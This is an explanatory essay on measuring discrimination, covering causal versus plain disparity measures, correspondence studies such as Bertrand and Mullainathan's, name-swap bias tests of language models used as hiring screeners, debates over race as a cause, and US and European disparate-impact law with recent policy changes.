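A causal estimate is more informative than a plain gap if there is good reason, from outside the data, to believe the causal diagram. The diagram is easiest to justify for an algorithm whose inputs are all recorded, because hidden factors can then influence its decisions only through those inputs. The analyst may also be able to change an applicant's group and run the algorithm again. The diagram is harder to justify for COMPAS, because its inputs and formula are not public, and harder still for human decisions and census incomes, because the records leave out much of what shaped them.

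If the diagram is poorly supported, splitting the gap can produce precise-looking figures without adding knowledge. A confidence interval usually covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records grows. In the example with hidden motivation, a million records would give a very narrow interval around a direct effect of 15 points, although the true effect is zero. An effect that is zero because the diagram omits an arrow is no better as evidence, since the analyst either assumed the arrow was absent or relied on an algorithm that may have missed it.

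The plain gap needs none of these causal assumptions, but it still needs accurate data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested common group measures on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the results. The reversed codes in the German credit file are an extreme case, and they distort both causal and plain measures.

Zanna and colleagues propose labelling each causal claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved, depending on how well it holds under other plausible diagrams. If the direct effect in the hiring example stayed between −8 and −14 points under all of these diagrams, and no plausible hidden trait could explain it, that would be strong evidence that the employer penalised minority applicants. If the effect ranged from −14 to +3, the 20-point gap would remain, but its cause would be unresolved.

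## Experiments that change only the perceived group

An experiment can answer some of the questions that records leave open, because the researcher decides which group each applicant appears to belong to. Two designs are common. In an audit study, trained testers from different groups apply for the same job, loan or flat. In a correspondence study, the researcher sends written applications from fictitious applicants and signals their group, usually through a name.

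### Matched testers

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes an audit of car dealers by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman. The testers were all 28 to 32 years old and had three or four years of education after high school. They wore similar "yuppie" clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and bargained from a script.

Even carefully matched testers differ from each other. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) add in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that testers know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Testers are also expensive, so most audits use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

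The economist James Heckman pointed out that an audit can show a gap even when the employer applies one standard to everyone, because groups may differ in the spread of qualities that employers see but researchers do not. Suppose an employer accepts everyone whose overall quality exceeds a fixed threshold. The testers' matched characteristics put them one point below it, and their other qualities add a normally distributed amount that averages zero. If this amount has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the employer accepts 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. If the matched characteristics instead put the testers one point above the threshold, the employer accepts 84% of the first group and 69% of the second. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how well qualified the researchers made their testers.

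### Why random names allow a simple comparison

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés instead of testers. They adapted real résumés from job websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick first names that were much more common among either white or black babies, and dropped those that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. They then answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four résumés each. One résumé of each quality, chosen at random, got a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the others got names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

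The causal diagram is very simple:

- random draw → name → callback
- résumé → callback

Nothing about the résumé influences the name, so there is no confounding path. For each kind of name:

P(callback | do(name)) = P(callback | name)

In a hiring file, the matching equation for group is an assumption, but here the researchers make it true by assigning the names at random. The two sets of résumés are therefore equally good on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The name does not affect the contents of the résumé, so qualifications cannot be a mediator. The risk difference thus estimates the average effect of the name on employers' decisions without any adjustment.

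Kline and colleagues used the same principle in their experiment with 108 large American companies:

| | White names: contacted | Black names: contacted | Difference | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% of 2,435 | 6.45% of 2,435 | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% of 41,837 | 23.0% of 41,806 | 2.1 points | 0.92 |

Both differences are far too large to attribute to chance. In the first experiment, an applicant with a white name needed to send about 10 résumés to get a callback, and one with a black name about 15. The callback ratio is much closer to 1 in the second experiment, mainly because the companies contacted applicants far more often. If the outcome is hearing nothing rather than getting a callback, the risk ratios are only 1.04 and 1.03, so researchers still have to choose a measure even when they randomise.

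Bertrand and Mullainathan also report that better résumés helped white applicants more than black applicants. Higher quality raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black names. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the gap between the two increases has a z of only about 1.1 if the résumés are treated as independent. In Bohren and colleagues' later experiment with car-industry firms, experience appeared to narrow the racial gap instead.

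### Which companies discriminate

Kline and colleagues wanted to know whether most large employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. At each company, they applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county. They sent up to eight applications per job, in pairs with one black name and one white name. In total, they applied for 11,114 jobs and counted any contact within 30 days.

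The racial gap varied considerably between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points after allowing for chance. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost.

Identifying the companies responsible is harder than estimating these totals. The companies received fewer than 800 applications each on average, so the estimated gap for any one of them could easily be off by two points. Kline and colleagues therefore used a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies it flags. With a limit of 5%, it flagged 23 companies, of which about one should be a false alarm. These 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

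Gaps tended to be smaller at companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers. Centralised hiring might reduce discrimination, but the experiment randomised names, not hiring practices, so the comparison between companies is a correlation and is open to confounding.

### The same test for language models

A language model that screens applicants is easy to test, since a researcher can show it the same application under two names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black name. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

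These are the results for eight of the models. A positive gap means that white names got more interviews:

| Model | Answered "yes" | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 | 1,396 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 908 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 1,775 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 2,803 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 975 |
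| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | −3.01 | 3,643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52% | −0.16 (not significant) | 895 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 1,406 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only one of the 14 models to favour white names. Seven newer models clearly favoured black names, two slightly favoured them, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

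Measured as a risk difference, GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is practically equal to that of the human recruiters in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Gao and colleagues consider the model's gap larger, but they put the recruiters' gap at 1.6 percentage points, while Kline and colleagues report 2.1. The risk ratios are very different because the model rejected so few profiles. A black name raised the risk of rejection by roughly 25% with the model, compared with 3% in the field experiment.

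The paper suggests that developers' later training of the models reversed the bias. This is plausible, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) has a better design for testing this because it uses ten open models, each available before and after the later training. It is also unclear why GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the sex test, since the paper describes the same advertisements and prompt for both.

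The last column of the table contains information that no experiment with human employers can provide, because an employer sees each résumé under only one name, while a model can judge both versions. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected the résumé with the black name and accepted the one with the white name in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap, but changing the name changed its answer in 12% of pairs.

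Those changes are not necessarily reactions to race, because the names in a pair also differ in length, spelling and familiarity. A model might be just as unstable if Katie became Claire. Swapping names within the same racial group would show how much of the instability comes from changing the name at all.

Results can also depend on how the researcher signals the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, and both the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A model could therefore pass a test that uses names but fail one that uses dialects or addresses.

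### What a name swap leaves out

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so if employers associate Lakisha with poverty, some of the effect may be a reaction to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks and the education of mothers who chose each name. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between first names within the same race and sex. These findings are some evidence against a class effect, but neither test would detect an employer who assumed that everyone with a black name was poor. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a name-swap study of how language models summarise résumés, treats its race and sex labels only as shorthand for what the names signal, which is a sensible way to read all these results.

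The experiments also cover a narrow part of the labour market. Kline and colleagues tested entry-level jobs, and Bertrand and Mullainathan tested jobs advertised in newspapers, although many people find work through friends and relatives. Both studies end when the employer first contacts the applicant, so they don't measure discrimination in interviews, offers or pay.

By design, these experiments do not measure indirect discrimination. A researcher who tested Duke Power's diploma requirement by randomly assigning names to applications would have found no gap if every application listed a diploma. There would also have been no gap if none did, because the company would have rejected them all. The requirement did its harm through a difference in qualifications between the groups, and the experiment removes that difference by giving both groups the same qualifications.

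### The objection that race is not a treatment

Statisticians have long debated whether race can be a cause. A slogan associated with Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, "no causation without manipulation", limits causes to things that an experimenter could in principle change, which seems to exclude race. It is also unclear what should stay the same when we imagine changing an applicant's race, because nearly everything else about the applicant, such as schooling and manner of speech, developed after birth and may depend on race.

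Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The treatment then acts on the decision-maker at the moment he or she learns the applicant's apparent race. An experimenter can change that perception, and everything that happened to the applicant earlier counts as background. Correspondence studies use this approach.

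Kohler-Hausmann thinks that this solves the practical problem but not the deeper one. Like many scholars of race, she holds that racial categories are products of slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social institutions, and that skin colour and names are only signs of a person's position within that system. If so, "the same person, but white" may not describe anyone, because the comparison is meant to change a person's social position while keeping qualifications that were shaped by that position.

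She argues that the same difficulty arises in how employers interpret résumés. Suppose a black applicant and a white applicant both list a high-school diploma. An employer who knows that schools in black neighbourhoods have had less money may value the black applicant's diploma less. The researcher could name a well-regarded, mostly white school on both résumés, but a black graduate of that school might prompt different assumptions, for instance about affirmative action. The researcher has no neutral way to make the credentials equal, because their meaning depends partly on who holds them.

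Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, turn this into a criticism of the usual formula. For a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone, the effect of perceived race is normally written as:

E[Y(black, x) − Y(white, x)]

x stands for the other facts of the case, such as the number of earlier arrests. The formula treats race and x as separate inputs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that people perceive them together, so the same x can mean different things depending on the person's race. They discuss a study in which Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged black and white people with similar cases at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging.

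Equal charging rates in such an experiment might not rule out discrimination. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by black residents and one in ten by white residents. Two earlier arrests then suggest about ten offences by a black defendant and twenty by a white one. A prosecutor who charges both equally often treats equal records alike, but is harsher on the black defendant relative to past conduct. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether people deserve equal treatment for equal records or for equal conduct, which cannot be determined from the charging data.

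Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point about sex. If a man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés and identical skirts, an employer who rejects only the man has treated them differently. People will disagree about whether this is discrimination, because a skirt means something different on a man than on a woman.

### What survives the objection

The measured effect of a name is still meaningful. Whether an employer would have called if the résumé had said Greg instead of Jamal has an answer whatever race is, because only the printed name changes. If the name Jamal makes the employer trust the diploma less, that loss of trust is part of the measured effect. More generally, a question about a decision rule needs no theory of race, as long as it specifies exactly which input changes.

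Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such questions are possible. In their example, an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches could study how people react to pointy hats, but that would differ from studying how they react to witches. The distinction is fair, but the narrower study is often enough. An applicant who is denied an interview because of a name has grounds for complaint even if nobody can say exactly what the name made the employer think.

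Explaining why that is discrimination still requires a theory. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) points out that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, not Katie with Claire. A preference for Claires would be irrational, but hardly anyone would call it discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that audits persuade people because most already believe that black and white applicants with the same résumé deserve the same response. She and Hu object that researchers present a moral judgement as if it followed from the method alone, but they do not dispute the findings of Bertrand and Mullainathan or Kline and colleagues.

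Another reply, by the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, treats race as a "bundle of sticks". Researchers would change one element at a time, such as name, neighbourhood or dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes each element has the same effect whatever the others are. Language models react differently to different cues, which gives her some support because it suggests there may be no single "effect of perceived race" for all the cues to measure. But this is not a reason to stop testing the cues separately.

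How much damage the objection does to a causal measure depends on what the measure asks people to imagine changing:

| Measure | What changes | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio | Nothing | None, unless someone reads it as an effect of race |
| Name swap, or a changed group label in an algorithm's input | One cue | Weak: the number stands, but calling it discrimination takes a moral premise |
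| Direct effect estimated from records | The decision-maker's perception | Moderate: the same entry in a file may mean different things for each group |
| Total effect, indirect effect or counterfactual fairness | The applicant's group, and everything that follows from it | Strong: the comparison may describe no possible person |

The measures in the last row are the most vulnerable because they require knowing what qualifications or income applicants would have had as members of another group. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that a causal diagram misrepresents sex by giving it a separate point, because social relations and meanings make up the category. If being steered away from mathematics was part of what it meant to be a woman in 1973, the arrow from sex to department choice at Berkeley connects sex to a part of itself. Phenomenal World (2019) extends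 the criticism to path-specific effects, which follow more paths but still start by switching race at the top of the diagram.

Some of these measures remain usable if we ask about a smaller change than turning minority applicants into members of the majority. In the hiring example, 6 points of the gap came from the minority's lower share of certificates. We can ask what would happen if a training programme raised that share from 40% to 60%, and the answer is the same 6 points. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a similar reading for health, where the imagined change is to equalise the social and economic circumstances of black and white people.

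Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the link between race and health would stay the same in a society altered that much. Her doubt is reasonable for a whole country, where equal wealth could change what race means and how people treat each other, but much less so for 20 extra certificates per 100 applicants at one employer.

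## How courts and regulators use disparity figures

In much of discrimination law, a gap between groups is a reason to ask the employer, lender or landlord for a justification, and the outcome then depends on that justification. A simple measure such as the selection ratio can therefore be useful in court even though it can't show why the gap exists. How useful it is depends on what a worker has to show before the employer must justify the gap, and American officials are now trying to raise that requirement.

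### The three steps in American employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a diploma requirement, the Supreme Court extended this to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer's motive. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) applied the same approach to supervisors' subjective judgements. Some justices added that the worker must identify the specific practice responsible for the gap between groups.

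A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. An Alaskan salmon company had mostly nonwhite workers in its cannery jobs and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Court held that this contrast was not enough, because many things besides the company's hiring practices could have produced it. The Court also left workers the burden of proving an employer's justification inadequate. Congress moved that burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but workers still have to identify a practice.

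The National Women's Law Center, in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), disagree about how strict the law should be but describe the same three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
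3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less impact.

The causal claim in the first step is about the effect of the employer's requirement, which is the difference between the current gap and the gap that would remain without it. In the earlier model of Duke Power, the company promotes 15% of black and 35% of white employees. If it promoted on experience alone, it would promote half of each group, so the diploma requirement causes the whole 20-point gap. This comparison changes only the company's rule, not anyone's race, so it avoids the main objection to measures of the total effect of race.

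A practice can cause a disparate impact even if the final promotion rates show none. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black and 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test. The employer then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court allowed black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because the higher overall promotion rate for black candidates did not help them.

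### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The statute sets no threshold for a disparate impact. The four-fifths rule comes from a panel of 32 experts that a California employment commission assembled in 1971. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for example with data showing that test scores predict job performance.

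*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) criticises computer scientists for treating the four-fifths rule as a rigid legal threshold. American courts have questioned the rule's arbitrary cut-off since the 1980s, and the guidelines that set out the rule allow a smaller gap to count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

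Courts also consider significance tests because the ratio doesn't account for chance. Suppose an employer gives each of 50 women and 50 men a 50% chance of a job. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's will still fall below 0.80 about 13% of the time. With 500 women and 500 men, this will almost never happen.

The four-fifths rule can also miss real discrimination. The selection ratio of 0.92 in the experiment by Kline and colleagues passes the test, although the applicants' names caused the gap. A significance test detects this gap, but with a large enough sample it will also detect trivial ones.

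Some courts therefore check practical significance by asking how many decisions would have to change before the result stopped being statistically significant. In the hiring file, eight more minority hires would lower z from 3.3 to just below 2.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Equality Act, employers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, and their motive is irrelevant. A "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has broadly the same principles.

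Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop manager who sets a minimum height so that all employees can reach the high shelves. The rule disadvantages women, who are shorter on average. Access to the shelves may be a legitimate aim, but the rule must also be appropriate and reasonably necessary, and a court would weigh the shop's need against the harm to women. If a stepladder would do, the height rule is hard to defend. In Britain the employer must address such alternatives when justifying the rule, whereas in America the worker must show that one exists at the third step.

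British courts have resisted fixed statistical thresholds. They require a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, but the claimant doesn't have to explain why the link exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they could bring a claim without knowing the reason. A claimant in this position needs the pass rates for the test, but doesn't have to decompose the disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

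### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disadvantage has to be. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, defend this flexibility but warn that it lets companies pick whichever measure makes their algorithms look best. They propose a standard form of evidence, conditional demographic disparity, based on an earlier test by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. The analyst divides applicants by a set of attributes R, such as department, and calculates two shares for each division:

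- A_R is the protected group's share of the people who got the favourable decision.
- D_R is the protected group's share of the people who got the unfavourable one.

There is a disparity if the protected group's share of the disadvantaged people (D_R) is larger than its share of the advantaged people (A_R). In Berkeley's six largest departments together, women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. An older legal test, "negative dominance", requires the protected group to make up more than half of the disadvantaged people, so the Berkeley gap would not meet it.

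Wachter and colleagues then calculate the shares for each department and average them, weighting by the number of applicants. Women make up 42% of the admitted group and 40% of the rejected group, a small difference in their favour. (The paper's table lists 313 admitted men in department B instead of 353. With the correct number, the shares are 41% and 39%.)

The two shares are closely related to the odds ratio. For any one table of applicants:

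OR = [D/(1−D)] / [A/(1−A)]

For the six departments together, this gives (0.46/0.54) / (0.32/0.68), or about 1.8. The shares alone do not reveal the admission rates, and the difference between them depends on the size of the protected group. Suppose an employer accepts 50% of the comparison group and 25% of the protected group:

| Protected applicants | Share of accepted (A) | Share of rejected (D) | Difference |
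|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| 100 of 1,000 | 5% | 14% | 9 points |

The employer treats protected applicants the same way in both rows, but a judge who saw only the shares might think the second case much milder. This is a weakness because Wachter and colleagues recommend the shares to judges for seeing how large a disparity is. Reporting the acceptance rates as well would fix it.

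A disparity figure alone does not show that a practice is illegal. A court still has to decide which attributes may explain a gap and how much disparity is too much. Searching every combination of attributes can also mislead, because some will show a disparity by chance.

### True and estimated differences

Sargeant and Magnusson are more concerned with the gap that an algorithm adds to differences that already exist. Let π be a person's true probability of an outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, and π̂ the algorithm's estimate. The error is ε = π̂ − π. Their proposed standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for every group among people with the same legitimate characteristics:

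E[ε | group, legitimate characteristics] = E[ε | legitimate characteristics]

Suppose that, among applicants with the same income, 10% of the comparison group and 14% of the protected group would default. Predictions of 10% and 14% meet the standard, even though they differ. If both groups' true risk were 10%, the same predictions would overstate the protected group's risk by 4 percentage points. When the groups' true risks are equal, the standard in effect requires equal average predictions for people with the same legitimate characteristics.

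The distinction is useful, but analysts can't observe π directly and have to estimate it from recorded outcomes, which can be missing or biased, as in the bail records. A court could therefore find the error as hard to establish as a causal effect.

Accuracy is also not always a defence. Insurers in the EU could use sex to set premiums until 2012, when a European Court of Justice ruling ended the practice, even though sex helped to predict risk. Sargeant and Magnusson also discuss a Finnish bank that refused a man credit for online purchases. The bank scored him by how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and place of residence, and did not ask about his income. Finland's discrimination tribunal prohibited the system. The scoring formula showed that the bank used group membership, so a disparity figure would have added little.

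### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those about lending and housing. The order exaggerates when it describes the liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, because a worker has to connect the gap to a practice and the employer can then justify the practice. A president cannot repeal the 1991 Act by executive order.

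Federal agencies have more freedom to change their own regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies the order directed to review lending and consumer cases, has also abandoned disparate-impact cases. At these agencies, a gap without evidence of intent is no longer enough to support a case.

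In employment, the main change is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel sent to the EEOC in June 2026. It declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that they push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate-impact law should only catch practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. This is how its reading compares with the statute and with British law:

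| | US statute | Office of Legal Counsel | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's first task | Show that a practice causes a disparate impact | The same, with specific facts about causation from the start of the lawsuit | Show that a practice causes a particular disadvantage, without having to explain why |
| Justification | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
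| Alternatives | Worker must show that one exists | Worker must prove that it is equally effective, including its cost | Part of the test of proportionality |

This reading requires more causal evidence from workers and less evidence from employers that their tests work. A plain gap could still help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. The office also presumes that high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Court ruled against such a requirement in *Griggs*. It explains that ruling by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, such as a test the company introduced on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory intent, so this explanation departs considerably from its reasoning.

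The opinion does not bind the courts. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims and that courts continue to cite the Uniform Guidelines. But in October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, it also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the Uniform Guidelines. If the Uniform Guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its basis in federal regulation, but the three steps will remain in the statute.

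In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit, including selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no causal analysis. Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. A duty to publish ratios does not itself create such liability, though a worker could use the ratios to help start a case.

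The Supreme Court may soon change the role of disparity figures in proving intent. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (PRRAC, 2026). Parents accuse a Maryland school district of designing its middle school admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children (Balingit, 2026). Their suit originally failed because Asian American students' share of those admitted was no lower than their share of applicants. The Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

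Comparing a group's share of places with its share of applicants can miss the effect of a policy. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants, and a new policy reduces its share of places from 60% to 45%. The group is still overrepresented, but it has lost a quarter of its places. If nothing else changed, that loss is the causal effect of the policy. A ruling that disproportionate harm need not be shown would make plain gaps less important in such cases and other evidence of intent more important. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect employment law.

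### Does the employer hold the explanation?

Defenders of crude measures usually argue that such a measure only has to start the inquiry. A rejected applicant knows little about the other candidates, while the employer has their files and knows what it was looking for. If applicants had to explain the disparity before they could see those files, many valid claims would fail.

This is a good reason to investigate when there is a clear gap, but not to assume that all is well when there is none. The university whose two departments had gaps that cancelled out would pass any test of its overall figures, and nobody would ask to see its records. Checking each practice separately, as the Court did in *Teal*, would catch some of these cases.

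The defence also assumes that the employer can explain its decisions. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. The 1991 Act partly deals with this by letting workers challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Under the traditional rule, an employer that cannot explain its tool would still have to show that the tool is job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel would make that much easier by presuming that selection procedures are job-related.

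Even an employer with complete records has an incentive to choose adjustments that make the gap disappear, as Duke Power could have done by controlling for the diploma. The worker's experts therefore need access to the same data, and some of it may soon be harder to get. In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end the yearly reports in which tens of thousands of private employers list their workforce demographics, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they cannot provide a selection ratio, but agencies can use them to decide where to investigate. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their own hiring for gaps. Employers that stop testing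 may not have an explanation ready if a gap is challenged.

The Office of Legal Counsel has a serious argument against making the first step of a disparate-impact case easy to prove. Almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers may try to avoid lawsuits by adjusting their decisions until the numbers match. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

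But requiring proof of causation from the start puts the burden on the worker, who has less information than the employer. Courts could reduce both problems by making the employer disclose the pass rates for each hiring stage before ruling on whether the worker has identified a practice that causes the gap.
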